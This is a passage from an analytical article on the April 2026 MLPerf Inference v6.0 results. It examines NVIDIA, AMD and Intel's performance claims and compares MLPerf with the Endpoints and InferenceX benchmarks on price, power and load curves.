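Intel improved the server score by 18% and the offline score by only 4%. As with NVIDIA's DeepSeek-R1 results, most of the server improvement came from losing less throughput to the latency limits. The B60 system's server throughput was 83% of its offline throughput in v5.1 and 93% in v6.0.

"Same hardware" may refer only to the cards. In its v6.0 footnote, Intel lists a Xeon 698X host processor with eight memory modules. In the v5.1 announcement, Intel (2025) based its cost estimates on a system with an older Xeon w7-2475X and two modules. If Intel ran the v5.1 tests on that system, the faster host may have contributed to the gain, since the host schedules requests and starts work on the GPUs.

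Using its own internal cost estimates, Intel claimed that the B60 offered up to four times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's L40S and up to 1.25 times that of the RTX Pro 6000. Intel's system was 3.9 times as fast as the L40S system offline and 4.4 times as fast in the server scenario, so the fourfold figure implies that the two systems cost about the same.

### What a processor can do alone

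In a stand-alone processor result, the server's general-purpose processors run the whole model from ordinary memory. Intel's entry used a server with two 128-core Xeon 6980P processors. Two features make this practical. AVX-512 instructions apply one operation to 512 bits of data at once, for example 32 numbers of 16 bits each. AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions) adds a unit to each core that multiplies small blocks of numbers, as a GPU's matrix units do on a far larger scale.

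The two processors generated 9.6 news summaries a second offline, or about 1,230 tokens a second. A single B200 in Lambda's v6.0 entry produced roughly 16 times as much. The processors may still be enough for an overnight job, since at 9.6 summaries a second they would summarise about 276,000 articles in eight hours.

The stand-alone processors are less suited to serving live users. Their server score was 38% of their offline score, compared with 90% for the four B70s. They have much less arithmetic capacity than the cards, so they probably take longer to process each new article, which delays the answers already in progress.

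Running a model on processors alone makes most sense when the model is small and the server is already there for other reasons. In a product presentation from October, Intel (2026) recommends processors for small language models, for guardrail models that screen requests and answers, and for choosing which model or tool should handle a request, while leaving planning and reasoning to GPUs. Intel also suggests running small models on the host processors of GPU servers, to use capacity the operator has already paid for. The MLPerf result is a rough guide to what an otherwise idle server could do, but it doesn't measure how fast the same processors would run a model while also managing eight busy GPUs.

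### Three claims about Xeon

Intel is the only server processor maker with stand-alone MLPerf results, and it presents this as a sign of leadership. Submitting the results does show commitment, and it gives buyers figures that other makers don't provide. But MLPerf can't show whether Xeon is faster than its rivals, because there are no stand-alone results for AMD's EPYC processors or any Arm-based server chip. Server makers, including Cisco, Dell, Quanta and Supermicro in v5.0, have entered their own Xeon systems, which provides a check on Intel's testing but no comparison with other processors.

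The v6.0 announcement also credits Xeon 6 with a gain of up to 1.9 times over the previous generation, which Intel dates to v5.1. But Intel had already reported an average gain of about 1.9 times for v4.1 in August 2024, over six tests that included image recognition, medical imaging and recommendations. It repeated the figure for v5.0 in April 2025, again as an average, and for v5.1 that September. By April 2026, Intel was describing the average as "up to" 1.9 times. The gain is real, but it dates from the change of processor generation in 2024, and the tests behind it did not include Llama 3.1 8B.

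Intel says that Xeon processors were the hosts in over half of the v6.0 submissions. A host receives requests, manages memory and assigns work to the GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic. Xeon's share of submissions reflects what server makers chose to build, and it includes systems whose speed comes mainly from NVIDIA's GPUs. A slow host can limit GPU performance, so the choice of host may affect results, but measuring the effect would require two entries with the same GPUs and software but different hosts.

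### Intel in v6.1 and its next GPU

Intel returned in September 2026 with the Arc Pro B70 and a Xeon processor. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the Xeon was again the only stand-alone processor in the round, but gives no scores for either product. Comparing the B70's results across two rounds should allow the same kind of check as for the B60, since the chip is unchanged and only the software and the host could differ.

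Intel is also preparing a datacentre GPU called Crescent Island. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) describes an air-cooled 350-watt card with 160 GB of low-power LPDDR5x memory in Intel's own version and up to 480 GB in partners' versions. With 160 GB, one card could hold GPT-OSS 120B and have about 95 GB left, more than four B70s would have left in total. The card also supports arithmetic in 4-bit floating-point formats such as MXFP4. The B-series chips don't, so they presumably store GPT-OSS in four bits but convert the numbers to a larger format before multiplying them.

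## Why all three chipmakers could claim to have won

NVIDIA, AMD and Intel could all announce success in April because each chose its own opponents, tests and size of machine. Nearly all of their main claims are true as worded:

| Claim | Compared with | Unit | Test and scenario | True as worded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA: highest throughput across the widest range of models and scenarios | all submitters | whole systems of any size, including partners' | all tests and scenarios | yes |
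| NVIDIA: 291 wins since 2018, nine times as many as everyone else combined | all other submitters | not stated | all training and inference rounds | impossible to check without a definition of a win |
| AMD: first result above a million tokens a second | AMD's earlier results | clusters of 87 and 94 GPUs | Llama 2 70B offline and server, GPT-OSS 120B offline | yes |
| AMD: level with the B200 | NVIDIA's B200 | eight-GPU servers | Llama 2 70B offline | yes, to within about 1% |
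| Intel: B70 up to 1.8 times as fast as the B60 | Intel's older card | four GPUs against four | GPT-OSS 120B offline | yes |
| Intel: only server processor maker with stand-alone results | other makers of server processors | a server with two processors | Llama 3.1 8B offline and server | yes |

### What the wording leaves out

NVIDIA's claim to the "widest range" of tests doesn't cover all of them. In the interactive scenario of Llama 2 70B, AMD's eight MI355Xs beat the best server with eight B300s by 4%. NVIDIA's table of April records leaves out Llama 2 70B because it covers only new and updated tests. The claim also doesn't account for system size. NVIDIA used 288 GPUs for its highest DeepSeek-R1 totals, while the Qwen3-VL record was set with eight.

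AMD's announcement, in Digital Terminal, says that the company passed a million tokens for the first time. Its previous best, in Wccftech's table for v5.1, was 648,248. The announcement's heading mentions breaking the million-token "barrier", which could suggest that nobody else had done it, but the text doesn't claim this. NVIDIA's platform also passed a million in April, on both GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1.

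The amount of work behind a million tokens varies between benchmarks. AMD's offline totals come to about 3,700 answers a second on Llama 2 70B but only 750 summaries a second on GPT-OSS, based on the answer lengths in the logs that Arunachalam and colleagues published. Each summary also requires processing a long article, which the score doesn't count.

In its comparison with the B200, AMD stresses the "breadth" of its results, meaning that they cover three scenarios of one model. NVIDIA measures breadth by the number of different models. AMD's reported leads on GPT-OSS shrink or disappear against the best B200 entries.

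AMD's claim that partners came within 4% of its own scores may understate the gap. Digital Today reports about 93,000 to 98,000 tokens a second for five partners' MI355X servers. If these are all server-scenario scores on Llama 2 70B, as the context suggests, the lowest is 7% below AMD's 100,282. The maximum gap of 3.5% that Principled Technologies gives may leave out the slowest partner.

Intel's April announcement compares its products with competing cards only on memory for the KV cache. It doesn't compare their measured speed with that of any rival's products. In September 2025, Intel had compared the B60's performance per dollar with that of two NVIDIA cards. Intel's stand-alone processor claim is about participating in the benchmark, and Intel made the same claim a year earlier in the heading of its v5.0 announcement, "Intel Xeon Remains Only Server CPU on MLPerf".

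MLCommons requires companies' claims about their results to be "clear and correct". Anyone can report a violation, and the company has three business days to take the material down. Repeat offenders risk a permanent mark against their results in the database. But the rules don't require a company to mention the tests it lost or skipped.

Some press reports dropped qualifiers from the results. StorageReview changed NVIDIA's "widest range" to the highest throughput on all submitted models and scenarios, which is wrong at least for eight-GPU servers. NAND Research attributed 2.5 million tokens a second to one full rack, but NVIDIA used four. It also said that Intel's four B70s can run a 120-billion-parameter model without splitting it, although no single card has enough memory. Wccftech understated NVIDIA's lead, reporting nine times as many wins as its nearest competitor rather than nine times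 as many as all others combined.

### Which hardware entered which tests

taekim reports that NVIDIA's was the only platform with a result for every model. In the following table, a dash means that neither the companies nor the press named a v6.0 result. The AMD column follows AMD's own list of entries.

| Test | NVIDIA | AMD | Intel | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | offline, server, interactive | – | – | – |
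| Qwen3-VL | offline, server | – | – | – |
| DLRMv3 | offline, server | – | – | – |
| Wan 2.2 | offline, single stream | single stream, open division | – | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | offline, server, interactive | offline, server, perhaps interactive | offline, server | – |
| Llama 2 70B | offline, server, interactive | offline, server, interactive | offline, server | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | offline, server | – | – | – |
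| Llama 3.1 8B | offline, server | – | offline, server | – |
| Whisper | offline | – | – | – |

It is unclear whether AMD submitted an interactive entry for GPT-OSS, because Arunachalam and colleagues list one in their summary but then describe only offline and server runs. Intel counts a fourth test for its GPU systems but doesn't name it in the announcement.

NVIDIA's table of records lists 12 first places, one for each scenario of the five new or updated datacentre tests. NVIDIA's chips had no competition for the five records on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-VL, and apparently none for the two on DLRMv3. On Wan 2.2, AMD's only official result was in the open division. The remaining three records are on GPT-OSS, where NVIDIA's platform beat rivals clearly in the server scenario and narrowly in the offline one.

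Server makers and cloud providers can still compete with each other in a test where every entry uses the same company's chips. Kanter describes participation in DeepSeek-R1 interactive as "robust", although every entry ran on NVIDIA hardware. Red Hat beat newer B300 servers on Qwen3-VL, which also had only NVIDIA entries.

NVIDIA treats its coverage as evidence. Its benchmark page put the April results under the words "Unmatched Versatility", and the company says it works with developers so that new models run on its GPUs on launch day. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because someone who buys a server for several years can't know which models it will have to run, and good results on language, video and recommendations suggest that the software will run the next one well. NAND Research adds that the partners' results show that others can reproduce NVIDIA's performance.

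How many of the tests a company enters depends partly on how many engineers it can spare for benchmarks, and NVIDIA's staff led the preparation of most of the new tests. A record on the product recommendation test is of little use to an operator who runs only one language model.

### How to count 291 wins

If NVIDIA's 291 wins are nine times the total of all other submitters, the others have about 32 between them. NVIDIA doesn't define what it counts as a win, and wins are not something MLCommons awards.

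NVIDIA's record count depends on whether the chipmaker or the submitter gets the credit. NVIDIA chips set all 12 April records, but partners probably submitted at least four of them. Nebius set the offline and server records on GPT-OSS, and Red Hat almost certainly set those on Qwen3-VL. NVIDIA compares its total with that of "all other submitters", which suggests it counts by submitter, but elsewhere it presents partners' records as results of the NVIDIA platform.

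The choice of opponent matters too. AMD published eight-GPU scores for five language-model scenarios, and the winner depends on the baseline:

| Eight MI355Xs compared with | AMD wins | NVIDIA wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, by AMD's percentages | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B200, best score in each scenario | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B300, best score in each scenario | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In the offline scenario of the GPT-OSS test alone, five results could each be truthfully advertised as a first place. Nebius has the highest total, a server with eight B300s leads the eight-GPU machines, Red Hat leads on the B200, AMD's cluster leads on AMD hardware, and eight B60s lead among Intel's systems.

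A submitter can always come first in a category narrow enough to exclude its competitors. Kamra, an engineering leader at Red Hat, reports 3,647 tokens a second on Whisper with two of NVIDIA's L40S cards and calls it the first and only L40S result on that test. The figure is useful to owners of those cards, but coming first in a category with one entry is not evidence of better performance.

A cumulative total also grows with every round and every added scenario, which favours companies that enter often. In its account of the 2.0 round, The Next Platform observed that NVIDIA submitted far more results than anyone else. NVIDIA even submitted results for Intel's and Amazon's hardware when those companies did not enter. NVIDIA's lead is real, since it also won most of the comparisons that rivals entered in April, but the total of 291 does not show how many of its wins were against a rival's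 chip.

### Why there is no overall ranking

MLCommons publishes a table that readers can filter by test and system, with no combined score. The designers considered one early on, and a 2019 presentation at Hot Chips, a processor conference, lists whether to normalise or summarise results among the "big questions". They decided against a combined score because any weighting of the tests would be subjective.

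AMD's results show how much the weighting can matter. A common way to combine ratios is the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. For the MI355X against the best B200 scores in the same five scenarios, it gives

$$(0.99 \times 0.97 \times 1.20 \times 1.02 \times 0.94)^{1/5} \approx 1.02$$

so AMD is 2% ahead. Without the interactive scenario of Llama 2 70B, the result is

$$(0.99 \times 0.97 \times 1.02 \times 0.94)^{1/4} \approx 0.98$$

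and AMD is 2% behind. Which calculation is better depends on whether the buyer needs fast answers, and MLCommons can't know that.

A combined score would also need a rule for tests that a company skipped. Counting them as zero would penalise chips designed for one kind of work, and ignoring them would reward companies for entering only their best tests. Reddi and colleagues point out that SPEC CPU, a long-established processor benchmark, requires results on all its components. They argue that this makes sense for general-purpose processors, but that AI systems are often highly specialised, so MLPerf lets submitters choose which tests to enter.

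MLCommons' messaging guidelines let anyone publish a combined figure, provided the publisher explains the method and doesn't present the result as official. The total of 291 wins is arguably such a figure, and NVIDIA's announcement doesn't explain the method.

### Why speed per chip is unofficial

The same guidelines treat throughput per chip as a derived metric, which a company may calculate as long as it makes the basis clear. The official score is for the whole system because, as Reddi and colleagues explain, MLPerf was designed to measure complete systems instead of individual parts.

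Throughput per chip depends on the host processors, links and software as well as the chip. Nebius and Red Hat, for example, got different B200 scores on GPT-OSS. The chip is also an awkward unit of comparison, since one MI355X contains eight compute dies and one of Intel's dual B60 cards contains two GPUs.

System totals have the opposite weakness, because a company can raise them by adding hardware. For v5.1, NVIDIA published a table of "Per-Accelerator Records", which Wccftech reproduced. NVIDIA's table of records for v6.0 gave system totals instead. Under the earlier method, NVIDIA's 288-GPU system would have lost both of its DeepSeek-R1 records to smaller machines, which produced more per GPU. NVIDIA still used per-GPU figures in April to show its software gains.

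### The companies that stayed away

When taekim asked about DeepSeek-R1, AMD said only that it intended to submit results in future, and did not explain why it had submitted none this time. AMD could evidently run the model, because in 2025 it claimed higher throughput than the B200 on DeepSeek-R1 in its own 4-bit tests. It has also published figures for a newer DeepSeek model through another benchmark, InferenceX, though it labels some of them unofficial.

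AMD may have held back on purpose. It said that in its v5.1 entries it had focused on efficiency, scalability and customer value "rather than chasing peak benchmark leadership". For the April results, lack of time seems at least as likely an explanation, since AMD also left its Wan 2.2 entry incomplete.

AMD hardware took first place on DeepSeek-R1 in September, which ruled out a limit of the chip as the explanation for the April gap. NVIDIA's headline figures for that round were all comparisons with its own systems, including a claim of 99% scaling efficiency from one GB300 rack to four.

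The absence of Google's TPUs is harder to explain. Google helped found MLPerf and submitted results on NVIDIA hardware in April, so it had the people and experience to enter a TPU, as it last did in v5.0 with the older Trillium chip. Neither taekim nor The Decoder reports a reason from Google. taekim sees the absence as a decision not to compete with NVIDIA, but Google may also have had better uses for its engineers, or enough demand for TPUs without benchmark results.

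Cerebras and other makers of specialised inference chips were also absent. In 2019, Reddi and colleagues cited estimates that more than 100 companies were working on such chips. In the April 2026 results, taekim names accelerators from only AMD, NVIDIA and Intel. Some of the 100 have presumably failed or been bought, but Cerebras is still in business and chose not to enter.

In 2021, AnandTech reported that many makers of custom AI chips said their customers weren't very interested in MLPerf numbers. One reader reasonably suspected that this explanation was self-serving, but a small company may also have good reasons to stay out. Tuning for a round takes months of skilled work, and a chip built to answer a few users very quickly may do poorly in tests that reward total throughput.

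A missing result is therefore weak evidence about a chip's speed. A company would usually want to publish a clear win, so a missing result makes a large lead on that test somewhat less likely, but it doesn't show that the chip is slow. MLPerf allows companies to skip a test or to withdraw a result after seeing the others, and readers can't tell which happened. Buyers also have no reviewed score for the missing chips to compare with the vendors' own figures.

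## What the scores leave out: price, power and changing load

An MLPerf Inference score measures a system's speed at one or a few fixed limits on delay. A buyer also needs to know what the system costs, how much electricity it uses and how it behaves when traffic rises or falls. In 2026, MLCommons launched a second benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, that fills some of these gaps. InferenceX, an earlier rival from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, fills others.

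### Price

No MLPerf score includes a price. If a system costs $p$ dollars an hour to own or rent and produces $T$ tokens a second, a million tokens cost

$$c = \frac{10^6 \cdot p}{3600 \cdot T}$$

A slower system can therefore be the better buy, as two invented systems show:

| Invented system | Throughput | Cost per hour | Per million tokens, fully used | Per million tokens, if users need only 70,000 a second |
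|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 tokens/s | $40 | 11.1 cents | 15.9 cents |
| B | 80,000 tokens/s | $28 | 9.7 cents | 11.1 cents |

System A would score 25% higher than B in an MLPerf table, but B's tokens are 12.5% cheaper, and 30% cheaper when neither machine is running at full capacity. In the April results, AMD's MI355X server trails the best B200 server by 6% on GPT-OSS 120B in the server scenario, so it would likewise be cheaper per token for anyone who could get it for 10% less.

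MLPerf leaves price out partly because there is no single price. Kanter told an audience in spring 2026 that the total cost of ownership depends on factors such as the data centre's location and the local price of electricity (Nutanix, *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs*, 2026). MLCommons is asking the industry how to represent that cost. Discounts could matter even more. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), the article that launched SemiAnalysis' benchmark, attributes the largest share of the cost to chipmakers' profit margins, which reach 75% of the selling price for some vendors.

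Benchmarks can standardise price, though. TPC (2025), a separate benchmark organisation, publishes a results table for its own AI test that lists total system cost, price-performance, energy use and the auditor's name. MLPerf's omission of price does limited harm to buyers with a firm quote, who can calculate price-performance themselves. It matters more to readers who have no quote and assume the fastest system is the best value.

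### Power

MLPerf has a power test, but submitters can skip it, and nearly all do. insideHPC counted two power submissions in v5.1, one from Lenovo for a datacentre system and one from GATEOverflow for an edge system. Kanter's message on v6.0 mentions none, so there were probably very few or none. The official results table would confirm this. Interest used to be greater. In April 2023, MLCommons announced 50% more power results than before, and MLCommons' *New MLPerf Inference v4.1 Benchmark Results Highlight Rapid Hardware and Software Innovations* (2024) still promised new findings on power.

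Measuring power takes extra work. The group in charge at MLCommons includes a list of approved power analysers among the planned products on its page, *Power*. *MLPerf Power* (2024), a paper from 20 organisations, explains that the basic principles are the same for every system, but the techniques depend heavily on its scale, which ranges from microwatts to megawatts. An analyser on the power cable can cover one server. A rack of 72 GPUs also has switches and liquid cooling, some of which it may share with other racks, so the submitter has to decide what to count. Companies probably also see little to gain from measuring power, since the settings that give the highest throughput may not give the best efficiency.

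The missing figures could change some comparisons. On GPT-OSS 120B offline, the score for eight MI355Xs is within 2% of the best score for eight B200s. Chen and colleagues give the rated power as 1.4 kW for an MI355X and 1 kW for a B200. Dividing the April scores by these ratings gives 8,480 tokens a second per kilowatt for AMD and 11,630 for NVIDIA, which is 37% more. That overstates the difference for a whole site, because host processors, networks and cooling use power too. When Chen and colleagues included that power in October 2025, they put NVIDIA's advantage on this model at 20%.

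How much power efficiency matters depends on whether the buyer is short of power. Electricity and data-centre rent usually make up less than 20% of the total cost, so Chen and colleagues estimate that a system producing 20% fewer tokens per megawatt is less than 4% more expensive to run. But an operator already using all of a site's power can't add machines to make up the difference, and loses the full 20% in output.

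Rated power is only a rough guide to consumption. GPUs draw less than their rating during decode, when they spend much of the time waiting for memory. SemiAnalysis at first estimated power by adding up the ratings of all the components, but InferenceX now publishes measured watts per GPU for some runs and withholds measurements that fail its checks, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX API reference*.

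### One machine, many speeds

A chatbot may have a thousand users at noon and twenty at night. Its operator also sets the batch size to favour either fast answers or high throughput. Chen and colleagues compare this to choosing between a city bus and a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own but carry very different numbers of passengers.

A graph of speed for each user, or interactivity, against total throughput shows the trade-off between them. Each test run gives one point. The useful points, which no other run beats on both measures, form the Pareto curve. An MLPerf score is one point near such a curve, at the test's latency limit.

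The curves of two systems can cross. Suppose a decode step takes system C 10 milliseconds plus 0.25 for each user in the batch, and takes system D 20 milliseconds plus 0.15 for each user (all invented). C might have faster access to the model's parameters, and D might handle each additional user more efficiently:

| Speed for each user | C: users | C: total tokens/s | D: users | D: total tokens/s |
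|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 tokens/s | 280 | 3,500 | 400 | 5,000 |
| 20 tokens/s | 160 | 3,200 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 28.6 tokens/s | 100 | 2,857 | 100 | 2,857 |
| 43.5 tokens/s | 52 | 2,261 | 20 | 870 |

D produces 43% more than C under MLPerf's usual server limit of 80 milliseconds per token, but C produces 2.6 times as much as D when the limit is 23 milliseconds.

Which system is cheaper can depend on how fast it has to serve each user. In SemiAnalysis's October 2025 tests, the MI355X summarised text with GPT-OSS 120B more cheaply than the B200 below 225 tokens a second per user, but the B200 was cheaper above that. On DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA's GB200 rack cost less than a single B200 server up to 90 tokens a second per user and more above that. Software has changed since, so these thresholds have probably changed too.

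MLPerf Inference partly covers this with several scenarios. Comparing a system's server and interactive scores shows roughly how steeply its throughput falls when each user must get tokens faster. But the speeds required in both scenarios may be far from what a service needs. Chen and colleagues put the practical range for GPT-OSS 120B at 150 to 200 tokens a second for each user, while MLPerf's server scenario requires 12.5 and its interactive scenario 50 or 67, depending on the source.

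### MLPerf Endpoints

The six-month schedule is also a problem because software gains and new models can arrive within weeks. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, was still the most popular MLPerf Inference test in April 2026. InferenceX, by contrast, already lists Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, as deprecated.

MLCommons developed Endpoints over nine months with more than 35 companies, including Nutanix. It uses the same client design as LoadGen++, so the tester needs only the network address of a model service. The service can run on the submitter's own servers or belong to a cloud provider that never reveals its hardware.

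For each run, the client keeps a set number of requests in progress and records the throughput, the speed for each user and the delays. It then repeats the test with more or fewer requests. Submitters must provide at least seven points per curve, according to Nutanix.

The graphs connect these points with steps, because a sloping line would suggest results that nobody measured. Suppose a system produces 5,000 tokens a second in total when each user gets 50 a second, and 6,000 when each user gets 30. A straight line between those points would imply 5,500 at 40. The system might not reach that, for example if it runs out of memory for caches somewhere between the two points. The step graph shows 5,000, the highest output measured at that speed or faster. Kanter says interpolation can misrepresent performance by 20% to 30%.

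MLCommons lets submitters change the batch settings and the way the model is split for every point on the curve. The curve therefore shows the best a system can do at each load when tuned for that load. A service with changing traffic that keeps one configuration all day would probably fall below the curve at some hours, and switching configurations may mean reloading the model.

Endpoints also replaces fixed rounds with rolling submissions. A company can submit a first curve when its product comes out and add points as its software improves. Other members still review the results. In practice, the first three versions came out about four months apart, in March, July and November 2026. Inference v6.1 followed in September, although Nutanix's article described v6.0 as the last Inference round in the old format.

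### The first Endpoints results

The first version, v0.5, was a demonstration at NVIDIA's GTC conference on 19 March 2026. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* lists AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and NVIDIA as the submitters. They tested nearly a dozen systems on models including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 Coder 480B.

In v0.7, published on 28 July, the cloud provider CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1 on 68 GPUs of a GB200 rack, which normally has 72. It reached 441,740 tokens a second (6,496 per GPU) with 16,384 requests in progress, or about 27 tokens a second for each request. But 5% of requests waited 5.77 seconds or longer for their first token, so the run would have failed the two-second limit in MLPerf Inference's server scenario. CoreWeave claims in the headline of its announcement that it "leads" the benchmark, but in the closing summary it claims only the highest throughput per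 GPU among GB200 NVL72 submissions. The announcement also gives only the busiest point, although the new benchmark is meant to show the whole curve.

Version 1.0 came out on 9 November with a test built around AI agents, which call tools and work through many turns. In a sample of 230 agent conversations, the median length grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, according to NVIDIA (2026). The benchmark checks the agents' tool calls against reference answers during the speed run, and the agents solve programming tasks in a separate test.

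Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) picks out two results for NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin rack that show how wide the range is:

| Requests in progress | Total tokens/s | Tokens/s for each request | First token, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 s |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 s |

The crowded system produced 61 times as many tokens, but each request ran at a fifth of the speed. If the hardware for both runs cost the same per hour, each token from the less crowded system cost 61 times as much. Nexithon Technologies recommends comparing systems by goodput per dollar, where goodput usually means the output that meets a chosen limit on delay.

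The v1.0 results also list power. NVIDIA used them for its claim that Vera Rubin delivers more than ten times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt, at a minimum of 50 tokens a second for each user on Kimi K3. The footnote makes it possible to see where this comes from:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens/s | 41,414 | 2,210 |
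| Average speed for each user | 50.4 tokens/s | 56.2 tokens/s |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens/s per kW | 410 | 37 |

The ratio is 11. The chosen minimum suits Vera Rubin, whose measured point is just above it. The GB300 point is 12% above the minimum. The system could perhaps have handled more users at exactly 50, but the step graph doesn't reflect that. The GB300 was also working far below its capacity, with one request per GPU, and better tuning might improve its result a good deal.

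The power figures are for provisioned power, which is the amount an operator has to reserve. The machines may have drawn a different amount. The Vera Rubin results were also provisional because MLCommons had not yet verified them.

Testing services through a network address makes accuracy checks more important, because a provider can change the model without telling anyone. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted services with its own copies of the same models and found that 24 scored lower by a statistically significant margin. Some providers have bugs, while others store parameters in smaller formats or cap the length of answers, changes that would improve their results in a test of speed alone.

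### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis launched its benchmark as InferenceMAX in October 2025 and had renamed it InferenceX by February 2026, when *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) described continuous tests on hundreds of chips. The original version ran every night and sent each system random text in three combinations of input and output length, such as 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out to imitate summarising. Random text kept systems from reusing stored caches, but real services do reuse them. InferenceX has since added AgentX, a test with long coding conversations.

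| | MLPerf Inference | MLPerf Endpoints | InferenceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | one score per scenario | curve of at least seven points | curve |
| New results | twice a year | rolling | continuous |
| Who runs the tests | submitters | submitters | SemiAnalysis |
| Who sets the rules | MLCommons members | MLCommons members | SemiAnalysis |
| Main check | accuracy tests, review by rivals | accuracy tests, review by rivals | public code and runs |
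| Price | none | no agreed method by May 2026 | SemiAnalysis' estimates |

SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* argues that static benchmarks quickly go out of date and that participants often submit test-specific software that customers would never run. The gains that companies reported soon after the v6.0 deadline support the first point well. The second is weaker for v6.0 because 20 submitters used vLLM, which is widely available. InferenceX also depends partly on the chipmakers. AMD and NVIDIA supplied hardware and recommended settings, although SemiAnalysis asked them to stay close to their public instructions.

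AMD (2026) argues that buyers can trust MLPerf because many companies write the rules together under a non-profit body, and contrasts this with "closed evaluation models that are controlled by a single organization". AMD doesn't name any such benchmark, and the description only partly fits InferenceX. SemiAnalysis controls it, but anyone can read the code, download the results without an account and follow a link to the run behind each one. The cost model is less open, since SemiAnalysis keeps part of the explanation for paying subscribers. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, praised the benchmark's "transparent, nightly results" when it launched.

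A dispute settled before the launch shows why formal rules are useful. NVIDIA's DeepSeek runs included a warm-up phase so that the software could finish compiling before timing began. SemiAnalysis had set no rule on warm-up, for which it accepted the blame, and the issue came up only because AMD noticed it. AMD hadn't realised it could do the same, and asked whether warm-up was allowed. The two companies and SemiAnalysis agreed to ban it and make the test up to five times as long, which reduced the effect of a slow start.

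Chipmakers still have influence over a benchmark run by a consortium. AMD says it is helping to lead Endpoints, and according to The Decoder, NVIDIA says it is driving the benchmark's definition. Other members at least get a vote, while SemiAnalysis can change InferenceX whenever it likes, which also lets it drop an outdated model within months.
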